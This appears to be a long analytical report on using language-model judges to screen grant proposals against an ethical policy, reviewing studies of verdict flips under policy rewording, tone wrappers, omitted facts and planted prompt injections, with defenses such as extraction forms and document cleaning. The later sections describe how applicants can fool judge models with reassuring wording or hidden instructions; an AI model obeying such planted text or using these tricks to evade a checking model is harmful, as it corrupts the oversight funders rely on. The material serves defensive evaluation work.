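A raw flip rate overstates the effect of wording, because a judge model sometimes changes its verdict when the input stays the same. This *run-to-run variation* persists at temperature zero, where a model always picks its most probable next word. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) put 500 hard questions from real court cases to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 at that setting. When asked the same question again, the models sometimes changed which party they said should win.

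Researchers can correct for this by also running the unchanged prompt several times. The *excess flip rate* is

$$\Delta_{\text{flip}} = P_{\text{flip}} - P_{\text{rerun}},$$

where $P_{\text{flip}}$ is the probability that a verdict changes when the policy is reworded and $P_{\text{rerun}}$ is the probability that it changes on a plain rerun. If 9% of verdicts change after a rewording and 7% change anyway, the excess is 2 percentage points.

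The subtraction can also hide a real effect. Suppose a judge model labels the dam "violates" in 50% of runs under wording A and in 90% of runs under wording B. Two runs under A disagree half the time, and so do a run under A and a run under B. The excess flip rate is therefore zero, although the new wording has nearly doubled the dam's chance of refusal. A low excess flip rate is reassuring only when run-to-run variation is also low. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) uses the same kind of subtraction and draws no conclusion from any test in which a model repeats its answer on fewer than 90% of identical prompts.

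### One safety policy in many wordings

The most thorough experiment on rewording a policy is *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026). The judge models read records of what AI agents had done, such as sharing a user's data or republishing an article, and labeled each record "safe" or "unsafe" under a policy with six criteria. Weng and colleagues tested three principles:

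- Rewording a policy without changing its meaning should not change verdicts.
- Making a policy more lenient should change verdicts from "unsafe" to "safe".
- Any remaining instability should fall on cases that people also find ambiguous.

The test with a more lenient policy is needed because a model that ignored the policy altogether would never flip under an equivalent wording.

The cases came from two public test sets, 300 from ASSEBench and 200 from R-Judge. ASSEBench gives every case a strict and a lenient human label. Weng and colleagues called a case clear if the two labels matched and ambiguous if they differed, and sampled 150 of each. GPT-5.4-mini judged all 500 cases, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 judged 200 each, and Gemini 3 Flash judged 300, of which 245 were usable. Each model judged each case three times under the original policy and once under each of five rewordings.

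Three of the five rewordings were meant to keep the policy's original meaning. They changed the sentence structure, swapped in synonyms or moved an exception to the front. Three annotators compared each one with the original on six points: the strength of the obligation, the behavior covered, the exceptions, who has to prove what, the default when facts are uncertain, and how serious a breach must be. A rewording counted as equivalent only if all three annotators found all six points unchanged. On the first attempt, 97% passed, and a language model rewrote the rest until they passed.

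The excess flip rates, in percentage points, were:

| Judge model | Run-to-run variation | Sentence structure | Synonyms | Exception moved | All three combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8 | 1.3 | −0.6 | 2.7 | 1.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7 | 3.5 | 1.1 | 6.4 | 3.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 9.1 | 3.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1 | 10.4 | 5.8 | 6.6 | 7.6 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 6.3 | 0.0 | −1.5 | −0.8 | −0.8 |

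Weng and colleagues' main result is that equivalent rewordings flipped up to 9.1% of verdicts above run-to-run variation. Gemini's figure for sentence structure was higher, at 10.4%, but it fell to 2.1% when they collected new data later. In the new data, DeepSeek's figure for the moved exception was 9.5%. They think the providers may have updated the models in between.

Switching from a strict to a lenient policy changed 32% to 71% of verdicts, depending on the model, with Claude lowest and DeepSeek highest. Of the 398 changed verdicts across the four smaller models, 397 went from "unsafe" to "safe", so these models do apply the policy they are given. Weng and colleagues conclude that the models react to meaningful and meaningless changes with "comparable strength". That seems too harsh, since the smallest effect of a change in meaning was about three times the largest effect of a change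 in wording. Sensitivity to wording is still a practical problem, because a funder normally uses one wording and can't see which of its verdicts depend on it.

The larger model, GPT-5.6-sol, had no excess flips under equivalent rewordings. Under the lenient policy, 59% of its verdicts changed, all in the expected direction. This is the most encouraging result for funders, though it comes from one model and 200 cases.

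A funder can't rely on a published ranking to choose a model, because the ranking can change with the safety policy. Under a second policy, GPT-5.4-mini went from the lowest excess flip rate of the four smaller models to the highest (6.1%), and Claude's fell to 0.5%. Applying any of these rates to funding is also an inference. The records had a median length of about 620 tokens and described things an agent had already done, whereas a grant application may run to forty pages and describes plans in the applicant's own words. The extra detail could make verdicts steadier, or it could give the model more passages to misjudge.

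### Moving an exception

For three of the four smaller models, moving an exception did more damage than the other equivalent rewordings, although GPT-5.4-mini's 2.7% is within statistical error. For example, one clause reads "The agent must not share private information without verified authorization." The reworded version puts the exception first, saying that sharing is acceptable with verified authorization and a violation without it.

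Weng and colleagues suggest that moving the exception to the front makes its condition more prominent, so the judge model treats it as a test that every case has to pass. In one example that fits this explanation, an agent had republished copyrighted public-health material. Both human labels were "safe", and DeepSeek also answered "safe" in all three runs under the original policy. With the exception at the front, it answered "unsafe" and gave as its reason that the agent had not verified its authorization. But DeepSeek gave much the same reason when only synonyms had changed, so the explanation is plausible but unproven.

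Funders should take the result seriously anyway, because ethical policies are full of exceptions for approved animal research, defensive equipment and the like.

Even text unrelated to the rules can change a model's verdicts. Adding a version number and a review log to the policy flipped between 2.5% and 10.5% of them. Some of that is run-to-run variation, but 35 of the 43 flips went from "safe" to "unsafe", which would be very unlikely by chance. A funder can delete such lines before giving the policy to the model.

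### Flips on clear cases

Weng and colleagues call a flip unreasonable if it occurs on a clear case under an equivalent rewording. Between 18% and 43% of the smaller models' flips were unreasonable, as were 31% of GPT-5.6-sol's.

These shares sound worse than they are because they depend heavily on how the sample was built. For Claude, DeepSeek and GPT-5.6-sol, two thirds of the cases with ambiguity labels were clear, and three of the five rewordings were equivalent. If flips fell evenly across cases and rewordings, about 40% of them would count as unreasonable. The shares also include run-to-run variation. GPT-5.6-sol flipped no more often on equivalent rewordings than on reruns, so its unreasonable flips probably have little to do with wording. They are still a problem for an applicant with a clear case, but the way to reduce them is to run the model more than once rather than redraft the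 policy.

The excess flip rate on clear cases alone is more useful. It was 2.7% for GPT-5.4-mini, 3.3% for Claude, 3.7% for DeepSeek and 6.5% for Gemini. For the first three models, the rates on ambiguous cases were nearly the same (3.8%, 4.0% and 3.3%), so a clear case gives an applicant little protection against an unlucky wording of the policy.

The study combines its results in a Policy Invariance Score:

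$$\text{PIS} = \max\bigl(0,\; 1 - 5\,[\,0.4\,\Delta + 0.3\,(1-R) + 0.3\,U\,]\bigr).$$

Here $\Delta$ is the excess flip rate under equivalent rewordings (zero if negative), $R$ is the share of strict-to-lenient flips in the expected direction, and $U$ is the share of unreasonable flips. GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.70, GPT-5.6-sol 0.54, Claude 0.47 and DeepSeek 0.28. Gemini scored between 0.03 and 0.41, depending on how one counts its unreadable answers. The score has the same weakness as $U$. GPT-5.6-sol loses 0.46 points entirely because of $U$, which puts it below GPT-5.4-mini, a smaller model that is more sensitive to wording. A funder would do better to look at the three components separately.

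### Moral verdicts and other judgments

The position of instructions in a prompt can matter more than their wording. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) asked four models who was at fault in everyday conflicts from a Reddit forum. Moving the same instructions from the user message to the system message changed 22.5% of verdicts, ranging from 11% for Claude 3.7 to 39% for GPT-4.1. Asking for the explanation before the verdict changed 22.8%. Run-to-run variation was about 8%, so most of each effect is real. Four models built to reason at length changed 19.4% of their verdicts, so they were not clearly more consistent.

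A judge model that screens proposals would probably change its verdict less often than the models in the Reddit study did. Those models had five verdicts to choose from, and half of the sampled cases had started out as "all at fault" or "no one at fault", which were among the least stable verdicts. Still, a funder that follows OpenAI's advice to put the policy in the system message should measure its error rates with the policy there.

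Newer models may answer moral questions more consistently when the wording changes. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) tested five model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on ten moral scenarios, each phrased two ways. Every model gave matching verdicts on nine or ten of the ten pairs. With so few pairs, the true rate could be 20 percentage points away from the measured one, and the study reworded the scenarios rather than a policy.

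Bellibatlu and colleagues have far more data, but none of it is about ethics. They gave 25 judge models 880 items under pairs of instructions such as "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?" Beyond run-to-run variation, rewording reduced agreement by 5.7 points when models judged factual accuracy, 4.5 when they chose the better of two answers, 3.4 when they chose the more relevant of two passages, and 18.1 when they rated a summary from 1 to 5. The first three losses are in the same range as Weng and colleagues' results.

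Subasic, Levert and colleagues found a much larger effect in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026). They gave five models five wordings of each judging prompt and measured agreement corrected for chance, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. Agreement was 0.89 when the prompt stayed the same and averaged 0.40 across wordings. Some of the wordings were not quite equivalent, though. One asks whether a response is "understandable" and another whether it is "clear and easy to comprehend", which is a stricter standard. But ten human annotators who worked from the same wordings reached 0.80, so the models seem more sensitive than people to small differences in wording.

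*Policy-as-Prompt* (Palla, Redondo García and colleagues, 2025) reports the test closest to a funder's situation, conducted at Spotify. GPT-4o-mini checked 2,115 playlist requests against six versions of a content policy. Its accuracy was almost the same with a version that had altered punctuation (78.9%) and a more concise version (79.0%), but it misjudged different requests under each. In a grant program, a similar rewording could change which applicants lose funding without changing the refusal rate or the accuracy.

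### The objection that crude scoring causes the flips

Hua, Tang and colleagues (*Flaw or Artifact?*, 2025) argue that much of the reported sensitivity to prompts comes from bad scoring. They tested seven models with 12 prompt wordings. On a set of science questions, a small Gemma model's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across the wordings when scored by the probabilities it gave the answer options. When another language model judged whether the answers were correct, the standard deviation across wordings fell from 28 points to half a point. Many of the apparent mistakes were right answers in an unexpected form.

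Weng and colleagues designed their study with this objection in mind. Their judge models choose between two verdicts, the software accepts loosely formatted replies and retries twice, and the analysis subtracts run-to-run variation. Gemini's excess flip rate still depends heavily on how unreadable replies are scored. Its reply to the reworded policy was unreadable in 153 of 735 comparisons. The rate is 7.6% if those comparisons are left out and 26.6% if they all count as flips.

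The problem remains, although the objection is right about some of the alarming numbers. In Hua and colleagues' own check, human annotators graded the answers to 300 questions under all 12 wordings, and 27% of the questions had right answers under some wordings and wrong answers under others. Bellibatlu and colleagues add that replacing crude scoring with a judge model makes it even more important to know how steady the judge is.

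### Rewording "harm life"

A funder can test its own policy in the same way, but it first has to decide which wordings really are equivalent.

| Wording | Equivalent to "we do not fund projects that harm life"? |
|---|---|
| Projects that harm life do not get our funding | Yes |
| We refuse to fund projects that harm life | Yes |
| We do not fund projects that harm living things | No: it clearly covers mosquitoes |
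| We do not fund projects that endanger life | No: a risk is enough, so a dam that might fail is barred |
| We do not fund projects that cost lives | No: the villagers lose their homes but survive |
| We avoid funding projects that harm life | No: it turns a ban into a preference |

Someone editing a website might write any of these versions without meaning to change the policy. If the verdict on the mosquito project changes between "harm life" and "harm living things", the drafter has changed the rule and the judge model is working properly. But if the verdict changes between "we do not fund" and "we refuse to fund" more often than it does when the same wording is rerun, the model is making an error.

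Moving an exception to the front of a rule can change what the policy allows. Rule 3 of the longer policy, which covers harm to vertebrate animals, has an exception for work that an animal ethics committee has approved. With the exception first, the rule might begin, "If the committee's approval is attached, harming vertebrate animals does not violate this policy." That wording would allow an approved ferret trial that is part of a weapons project, which rule 2 is supposed to stop. The sentence has to end with "does not violate this rule" so that the exception applies only to rule 3.

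Weng and colleagues calculate that, when run-to-run variation is 5%, a test needs about 185 cases to detect an excess flip rate of 5 percentage points and about 477 to detect one of 3 points. Many funders have that many old applications. Small shifts are worth looking for. In the earlier example of 1,000 proposals, a new wording that lowered specificity from 95% to 93% would raise false refusals from 49 to 69.

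### Definitions, checklists and fixed wording

Defining a policy's terms probably helps, though the evidence is indirect. Palla and colleagues added facts and examples to their policy step by step, and average accuracy rose, though not equally for every category. A wordier version with the same content had the lowest accuracy, and one with headings and bullet points had the highest. A drafter should therefore add information to the policy but leave out padding. Subasic and colleagues found more agreement across wordings when models judged whether an answer was correct or supported by evidence than when they judged its overall quality. That fits the idea that concrete criteria make judgments more stable, but neither team measured the excess flip rate before and after defining the terms of a vague rule.

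A checklist of yes/no questions avoids the rating scale, a known source of instability. When Bellibatlu and colleagues reduced the five-point coherence ratings to high or low, the loss from rewording shrank from 18.1 to 7.4 points. But each question adds another answer that could wrongly change, so long checklists are safer for flagging proposals than for refusing them. If a single "yes" means refusal and each of ten answers has an independent 1% chance of wrongly changing to "yes", an acceptable proposal has nearly a 10% chance of being refused.

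Keeping the same wording for a whole funding round ensures that all applicants face the same version of the rule. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) goes further by converting the criteria into a locked specification and then adjusting the scores statistically. With GPT-4o-mini, this kept scores fairly steady when the original criteria were reworded or reordered, though the task was grading texts. A bad wording would still affect every applicant, so the funder should test several wordings on past cases before choosing one.

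The funder also has to keep the same model version and prompt layout, and repeat the test whenever the provider changes the model. Palla and colleagues recommend logging every change to a prompt and the reason for it. This would help a funder explain why two similar proposals got different verdicts.

Another option is to rely less on the policy's wording. The system in *Case as Judge* (2026) finds similar past cases and judges a new one by a vote of their labels, so a platform can change its policy by editing the collection of cases. But its developers trained it on 100,000 annotated posts, and a funder with a few dozen ethical refusals would often find no close precedent.

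### Voting over several wordings

A funder can also have the model judge each proposal under several equivalent wordings of the policy and take the majority verdict. If the model wrongly labels an acceptable proposal "violates" under one wording in ten, and the errors are independent, a majority vote is wrong 2.8% of the time with three wordings and 0.9% with five.

Subasic and colleagues found that combining prompts made verdicts substantially more robust. A selective version achieved 86% of the full benefit with about twice the computation of a single prompt, instead of five times as much. Weng and colleagues leave voting over equivalent wordings of a policy to future work, but they derive a limit on how often the majority verdict of three different judge models flips. If flips are independent and have an average probability of $u$, the majority verdict flips with probability at most $3u^2$.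 They set $u$ to 0.35, roughly the highest average share of flips that were unreasonable among three of their models, and get a useless limit of 37%. But $u$ should be the probability of a flip, and the smaller models' raw flip rates were about 4% to 9%. With $u$ at 8%, the limit is 1.9%, which makes voting look much better.

Voting across models has a weak point, which is that their errors may not be independent. Weng and colleagues found that different models flipped on largely different cases, which favors voting. However, Bellibatlu and colleagues cite a finding that nine leading judge models together carried only about two votes' worth of independent information, because their errors were correlated. These findings can both be true, since models may flip on different cases and still share the same consistent errors, and voting removes only the flips.

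Voting across wordings makes an error more likely when the judge model gets most wordings wrong. If it gets a proposal wrong under 60% of wordings, a vote over five independent wordings is wrong 68% of the time. If it takes "life" to include insects under every wording, all five votes go against the mosquito project, although the funder may never have meant to protect mosquitoes. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a similar problem in a US animal-cruelty case, where a judge asked ChatGPT whether leaving a dog in a car for over an hour in 98-degree heat was harmful. Asking in five different ways would have produced more answers without settling what counts as harm under the law.

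Voting also can't help if the policy has too little effect on the model's verdicts. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reversed the meaning of criteria for judging health conversations, which should have changed every verdict. Only 16.8% changed in tests with a Gemma model and 32.2% with a Llama model. A small language model wrote the reversed criteria, so some may have been faulty, but a judge model that behaved like this would look very stable when the policy was reworded without changing its meaning. A capable model can also be stable and still judge poorly. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) cites an experiment on the meaning of legal terms in which GPT-5 with reasoning was fairly robust to changes in the prompt, but its answers still correlated poorly with human judgments.

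A split vote is at least a useful reason to send a proposal to a human reviewer, who should probably decide before seeing the votes. *Incoherent by Design?* (2026) describes an experiment in which ChatGPT's inconsistent advice on moral dilemmas shifted people's judgments, and they underestimated its influence.

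## Experiments that change the applicant's text, including planted instructions

A funder chooses the wording of its policy, but the applicant writes the proposal and gets the money if the verdict is "does not violate". Most applicants will try to make their project sound good, as they always have. Human reviewers may respond to that too, since *The Rise of Large Language Models* (2026) cites research linking promotional language in grant proposals to funding success. A judge model also lets applicants test a draft many times on a similar model before submitting it, and plant text meant for the model instead of a human reader.

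### Reassuring and alarming wording

Researchers can test whether a judge reacts to tone by adding a sentence or two to a text and leaving the rest unchanged. Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) did this in *Style Over Substance* with 600 chatbot replies to harmful requests. The chatbot had given harmful help in 300 of them and declined in the rest. The team wrote nine short additions, which they call wrappers. Six make a harmful reply sound responsible, and three make a harmless one sound dangerous. Eight automatic judges labeled the replies "safe" or "unsafe" with and without the wrappers.

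The table shows the highest flip rate that any wrapper produced for each language-model judge. It counts only replies the judge had labeled correctly without a wrapper.

| Judge | Run-to-run variation | Reassuring wording ("unsafe" to "safe") | Alarming wording ("safe" to "unsafe") |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, ordinary prompt | 0.5% | 19.9% | 1.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini, content-only prompt | 0.5% | 1.7% | 2.3% |
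| Llama Guard 4 | 0.3% | 12.3% | 1.1% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 4.8% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Qwen-Plus | 0.8% | 2.7% | 2.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.0% | 0.4% | 1.8% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 1.5% | 0.3% | 1.2% |

The eighth judge was a keyword filter. One alarming sentence made it apply the label "unsafe" to all 287 harmless replies it had previously judged correctly.

Most of the language models' verdicts barely changed, but two models had a serious weakness. The worst wrapper for GPT-4o-mini makes the text look like a refusal but leaves the harmful answer in place. It flipped 19.9% of that model's correct "unsafe" verdicts and 0.4% of Claude's. It flipped only 8.3% of Llama Guard 4's, but that model was more easily misled by a claim that the material was for teaching. A funder therefore can't find one model's weak spot by testing another. Under all nine wrappers, the verdicts of the specialist gpt-oss-safeguard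 changed no more than they did between repeated runs. The same was true of DeepSeek, but its verdicts varied so much between runs that this is weak evidence that it resists the wrappers.

Running the judge again helps little. When Zhou and colleagues took the majority of three verdicts, GPT-4o-mini's worst flip rate fell only from 19.9% to 18.2%. Llama Guard 4 gave the same wrong answer nearly every time.

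Changing the prompt worked much better. The ordinary prompt already told GPT-4o-mini to judge content instead of tone, and warned about replies that begin by declining and then help anyway. A shorter prompt told the same model to ignore tone, disclaimers and framing and to look only for specific, usable harmful content. This cut the 19.9% to 1.7%. The comparison involves only two prompts, so it isn't clear which difference between them mattered, but the change is easy for a funder to try.

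The flip rate also varied widely by type of harm. The wrapper that most affected GPT-4o-mini flipped 46% of its verdicts on disinformation and 29% on physical harm, but none of 17 on malicious code. The likely reason, according to the study, is that an added sentence blends into prose more easily than into code. Grant applications are nearly all prose, so they may be more vulnerable. Two added sentences carry less weight in a forty-page application than in a short chatbot reply, but an applicant can write the whole application in the same soothing tone.

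Disclaimers meant to reassure the judge can also make it detect more harm. Two of the disclaimers each led Claude to catch ten harmful replies that it had missed before, and it missed none that it had caught before.

The study's most useful distinction for funders is between tone and claims. Wrappers that added only tone flipped 2.1% of GPT-4o-mini's correct verdicts, 1.7% of Llama Guard 4's and at most 0.6% of any other model's. Wrappers that also made a claim, such as a purpose for the material, flipped 6.2% and 5.3% for the two weaker judges. In a grant application, "our team cares deeply about animal welfare" should not affect the verdict on the ferret trial. "An animal ethics committee has approved this trial" should affect it under rule 3 of the longer policy, but only if the approval is attached. The prompt should therefore tell the model to ignore tone and to treat a claim as unproven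 until a document supports it. Telling the model to ignore all framing would go too far, because it would then ignore documented claims as well.

The test used chatbot replies, and its general models were small or mid-sized, so the rates are only a rough guide. The flips do seem to be real errors. Human annotators, one of them an author of the study, checked 100 flips, confirmed 90, and traced the other ten to wrong labels in the original test set. If all 20 harmful proposals in the earlier example of 1,000 came with wording as effective as the worst wrapper, the judge model would catch about 14 of them instead of 18.

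### Weaknesses and omissions

An applicant may also leave out the damaging fact. The closest evidence on this concerns scientific merit. Thorne, James and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Based Grant Proposal Review via Structured Perturbations*, planted 42 flaws in six real proposals to the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, a British public funder. Some were additions or swaps, such as an inflated budget or an irrelevant project partner. Many were deletions of material such as cost justifications, staff and explanations of acronyms.

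The proposals were confidential, so the team ran an open-weight model, gpt-oss-20b, on its own machines. It tried three ways of organizing the review:

- The model read the whole proposal in one prompt, often more than 30,000 tokens long.
- The model reviewed four groups of sections separately, covering the research plan, the team, the costs and the ethics.
- The model played five reviewers with different priorities, including an ethics assessor. They ranked one another's reviews, and a "chair" wrote the final one.

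A review got credit only if it criticized the planted flaw or an obvious consequence of it. Across all three set-ups, the reviews found 21.2% of the flaws. The table gives the share that each set-up clearly identified.

| Planted flaw | Whole proposal | Section by section | Five reviewers and a chair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor fit with the funding call | 35% | 53% | 32% |
| Budget | 26% | 36% | 25% |
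| Timeline | 21% | 27% | 14% |
| Expected impact | 4% | 30% | 4% |
| Team's competence | 7% | 11% | 7% |
| Clarity | 1% | 15% | 2% |

Reading section by section also gave steadier scores. About half of the variation in its scores reflected real differences between versions of the proposals, compared with 14% for the single prompt and 11% for the five reviewers. Thorne and colleagues suggest this is because models can find a single fact in a very long text but get worse at reasoning about it as the text grows. Adding reviewers didn't solve this problem, because each one still had to read the whole proposal.

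Harshness is probably not the main reason for the advantage, though it may contribute, because a reviewer who complains more will catch more of the planted flaws. The section-by-section reviews scored proposals about 1.2 points lower on a six-point scale. But 48% of their comments were negative, compared with 42% for the single-prompt reviews, which found far fewer flaws.

The high figure for fit with the funding call is less impressive than it looks, because those flaws were in the text of the call. The model may have seen many similar calls in training and noticed that something was odd, whereas it had never seen the proposals. It did worst on clarity, and none of its reviews mentioned that the explanations of acronyms were gone. Models learn to work out what a writer probably meant, which is usually helpful, but here the model filled a gap that a reviewer should have pointed out.

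None of the planted flaws concerned ethics, so the numbers can't be applied to judgments of harm. The tendency to fill gaps is still worrying, though. If the application for the dam doesn't mention the two villages and a checklist asks whether the project moves people out of their homes, a model that fills gaps may answer "no" instead of "not stated". Rule 5 of the longer policy would then not send the proposal to a person.

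The best remedy is probably to change the application form. If the form asks how many people live on the affected land, an applicant has to answer, leave a visible blank or lie. The funder can also require the judge model to quote the passage behind every "no", and treat an answer without a passage as "not stated". For large projects, somebody should check the important facts against an outside source such as a map or a company register, since facts left out of an application can't be found by reading it more carefully.

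A model that reads an application section by section can miss harm that is apparent only when the sections are considered together. The research plan might describe a heat sensor in neutral terms while the list of partners names a missile manufacturer, and a model that reads the two separately may pass both. Collecting the relevant facts from each section and then judging them together would be safer.

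### Planted instructions

Prompt injection is text in a submitted document that is meant as an instruction to the model. *IntraGuard* (2026) describes the indirect form, in which someone hides the instruction in outside material, such as a web page, e-mail or manuscript, and the model follows it instead of the user's request.

Planted instructions can work because a language model receives the funder's instructions, the policy and the application as one sequence of tokens. Developers train models to give the system message priority over the user message, but this priority is a learned tendency. A spreadsheet program keeps the code that adds up a column separate from the numbers in it, so no entry can change how the addition works. A language model has no such separation, so any sentence in the application can in principle affect the verdict as an instruction would.

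*When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (Zhu, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) describes this as an inherent inability to tell information from instructions. That is a bit too strong, given how much the results below differ between models. Training evidently helps a lot, though it does not guarantee that a model will tell the two apart.

The technique has also worked outside experiments. According to *IntraGuard*, the organizers of ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, used it to identify 398 reviewers who had broken the conference's reviewing rules, and rejected those reviewers' own submissions. Grant applicants have a more direct incentive to use it than conference organizers do.

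### The effect on different models

The available measurements come from reviews of scientific papers. In the broadest study, *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) had 12 models review 898 conference papers with and without a planted request for a favorable review. They looked at the papers each model had originally scored below 8 out of 10. The table shows results for eight of the models, with a range where there are separate results for three conferences.

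| Model | Papers whose score rose | Papers lifted to 8 or above |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 76% | 70.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 77% | 67.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 68% | 67.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 66% | 56.3% |
| GPT-5-mini | 10–20% | 7–8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9–13% | 0–8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 9.5% | 1.8% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 8–22% | 0% |

The right-hand column makes strict models look better than they are. GPT-5.4-mini initially scored nearly every paper below 8, so a paper often needed a large increase to reach that score. The share of scores that rose at all is a fairer comparison, and the gap is still large on that measure. Some of the small increases may be run-to-run variation, which the study doesn't subtract.

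A model's release date poorly predicts its resistance to manipulation. Gemini 3 Flash, released four months after GPT-5-mini, was far easier to manipulate. The results also depend heavily on the material being judged. GPT-4o-mini raised its score for 96% of the low-scoring papers from one conference and 26% of those from another.

Accept-or-reject decisions are closer to a funder's verdict than scores are. Sahoo, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *When Reject Turns into Accept*, tested 13 models with 15 kinds of planted text. None of the 15 raised the share of papers that GPT-5 or GPT-5-mini accepted. The largest increase was 2 percentage points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 4 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 13 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Among the open-weight models, Mistral Small had the largest increase, at 86 points. The commercial models judged only 50 papers each, so the study could easily have missed a weakness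 that affected a few percent of papers.

GPT-5-mini is not immune to planted instructions. Zhu and colleagues tested it on 1,441 papers, and a general request for a positive review raised its average score by only about 0.35 points out of 10. More specific instructions were much more effective. Asking for a perfect score worked in 30% of cases, as did asking the model to mention a single weakness. The older GPT-4o-mini complied in 57% and 81% of cases, respectively. The GPT-5 family is therefore much more resistant than its predecessors, but a low success rate in one test doesn't show that a model would resist other attacks.

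An earlier benchmark, *MMReview* (Gao, Ruan and colleagues, 2025), found similar differences between models. A planted instruction raised the scores of 90% of papers with Qwen3-8B, 36% with ChatGPT-4o and 12% with Claude Sonnet 4. Claude lowered its score for 26% of the papers. It may have penalized the attempt, or its scores may have varied between runs.

In tests by Sahoo and colleagues, planted text raised the acceptance rate of gpt-oss-20b by up to 47 percentage points. This should worry funders who like the specialist model, gpt-oss-safeguard, because it is gpt-oss with extra training. That training may have made it more resistant to instructions, but its steady judgments under reassuring wording don't show this, because a planted command is different from a change of tone.

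### From merit scores to harm verdicts

These benchmarks all measure scientific merit. There seems to be no published test of whether planted instructions change a verdict on a proposal under an ethical policy. Sahoo and colleagues had models score seven criteria, including ethics, but they report results for the total score. The wrapper study uses harm verdicts, but its wrappers contain no instructions to the judge.

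There are reasons to expect harm verdicts to be harder to change than merit scores. Merit is a matter of degree, so a model can easily justify an extra point. Whether a project develops a weapon has a more definite answer, at least under a policy that defines its terms. Developers also train models to be careful around weapons and violence, so a request to approve a missile sensor might make the model more cautious.

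But that training may not help here. Zhao, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Reviewer See the Full Picture?*, point out that a manipulated review is too favorable but contains nothing dangerous, so defenses that look for harmful output miss it. The words "does not violate" contain nothing dangerous either. The applicant also needs to change only one of the model's answers, whereas an author who wants a higher review score may have to change several.

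The running example, in which the model misses 2 of 20 harmful proposals, shows roughly how much the choice of model matters. Suppose that 5 of the 20 contain planted instructions. If the instructions succeed 71% of the time, as with Gemini 3 Flash, the model misses about 5 of the 20. If they succeed 2% of the time, as with GPT-5.4, it still misses about 2.

Applicants who plant instructions are also unlikely to be a random sample. Those whose projects break the funder's policy have more to gain from the risk than those with harmless projects, because they may see no other way to get the money. A funder that tests its judge model on old applications, written before anyone expected a model to read them, will therefore tend to overestimate how many harmful proposals the model catches.

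### Defenses and their costs

The simplest defense is to keep the policy in the system message and the proposal in the user message, as OpenAI recommends. Sahoo and colleagues did this, and their planted text still worked on most of the open-weight models. A warning about planted instructions is also worth including in the prompt, but the model processes the warning and the proposal together as one sequence of text.

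A funder can also clean the document before giving it to the model. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) proposes converting every application to a standard plain text that keeps only the section structure and the words a human reader would see. This removes many places to hide instructions. It also removes maps, photographs and diagrams, and a site map may be the only part of the dam application that shows the villages. The conversion does not protect against instructions in plain view or persuasive writing.

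Gao and colleagues found that planted text generally had less effect when models received a paper's figures along with its text. With one large Qwen model, 78% of scores rose without the figures and 57% rose with them. With a smaller Qwen model, the share increased from 19% to 28% when the figures were included, so including them is not a dependable defense. Attackers can also alter the figures themselves, which Zhao and colleagues did to raise scores by up to 14 points, on a scale where the largest possible change is 80.

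Another approach is to detect planted instructions. Zhao and colleagues split each paper into passages and compare each passage with a collection of known attacks, which makes a single suspicious sentence easier to find in a long document. They report no false alarms. The method will presumably do worse on new attacks, however, and even a 1% false-alarm rate would mean accusing about ten of every 1,000 innocent applicants. Those accused may include computer scientists who want to study prompt injection.

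A person should therefore review any detected attempt. The attempt is not evidence about whether the project is harmful. Li and colleagues note that ICLR, another machine-learning conference, classifies hidden instructions to language models as research misconduct. A funder could adopt a similar rule, but it should record rejections on those grounds as misconduct and not count them as ethical refusals.

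Developers can also train a model to resist attacks. *SafeReview* (Xin, Weng and colleagues, 2026) trains one model to write attacks and another to give the same review with and without them. The second model resisted new attacks, including those from other kinds of model, better than fixed defenses did. Few funders could do this training themselves, and those that did would have to repeat it whenever they changed models.

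A more promising option for most funders is to separate extraction from judgment. One model reads the application and fills in a short form, with entries such as "people displaced: yes, no or not stated" and the passage that supports each answer. A second model, or an ordinary program, applies the policy to the form without access to the application. Planted text can still corrupt the form, but applicants can no longer simply use it to request a verdict, and a person can check a dozen entries against their quoted passages in a few minutes. The drawbacks are the extra step and the loss of any information the form doesn't cover, so a project that causes harm in a way nobody foresaw would probably get through. This assessment is based on the design alone, because the benchmarks above don't measure how well it works.

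Human checks are the last defense against manipulation, but funders can easily apply them to the wrong applications. Sandström and Thelwall (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?*, mention that the la Caixa foundation uses language models to sort proposals and sends the lowest-scoring ones to human experts. An applicant who raises their score therefore also avoids the human check. The same problem arises when a model flags harm and people review only the "violates" verdicts. To catch manipulation, the funder has to check some of the approvals too. Reviewers need both the text the model received and the document as it appears on the page, because the two may differ.

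### A record that outsiders can check

If an applicant appeals, or a journalist asks why the funder approved a weapons part, the funder needs to show what the judge model read and which policy it applied. Bicakci describes a system that would produce such evidence for each application:

1. The system computes a digital fingerprint of the original file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file.
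2. It converts the file to plain text, logs anything suspicious and takes a second fingerprint.
3. The model runs in a sealed part of the processor that the computer's operator cannot read or alter. The hardware signs a statement of which model, scoring rules and prompt it loaded.
4. The system signs and dates the result before it leaves the sealed part, and stores it in a log that reveals later changes.
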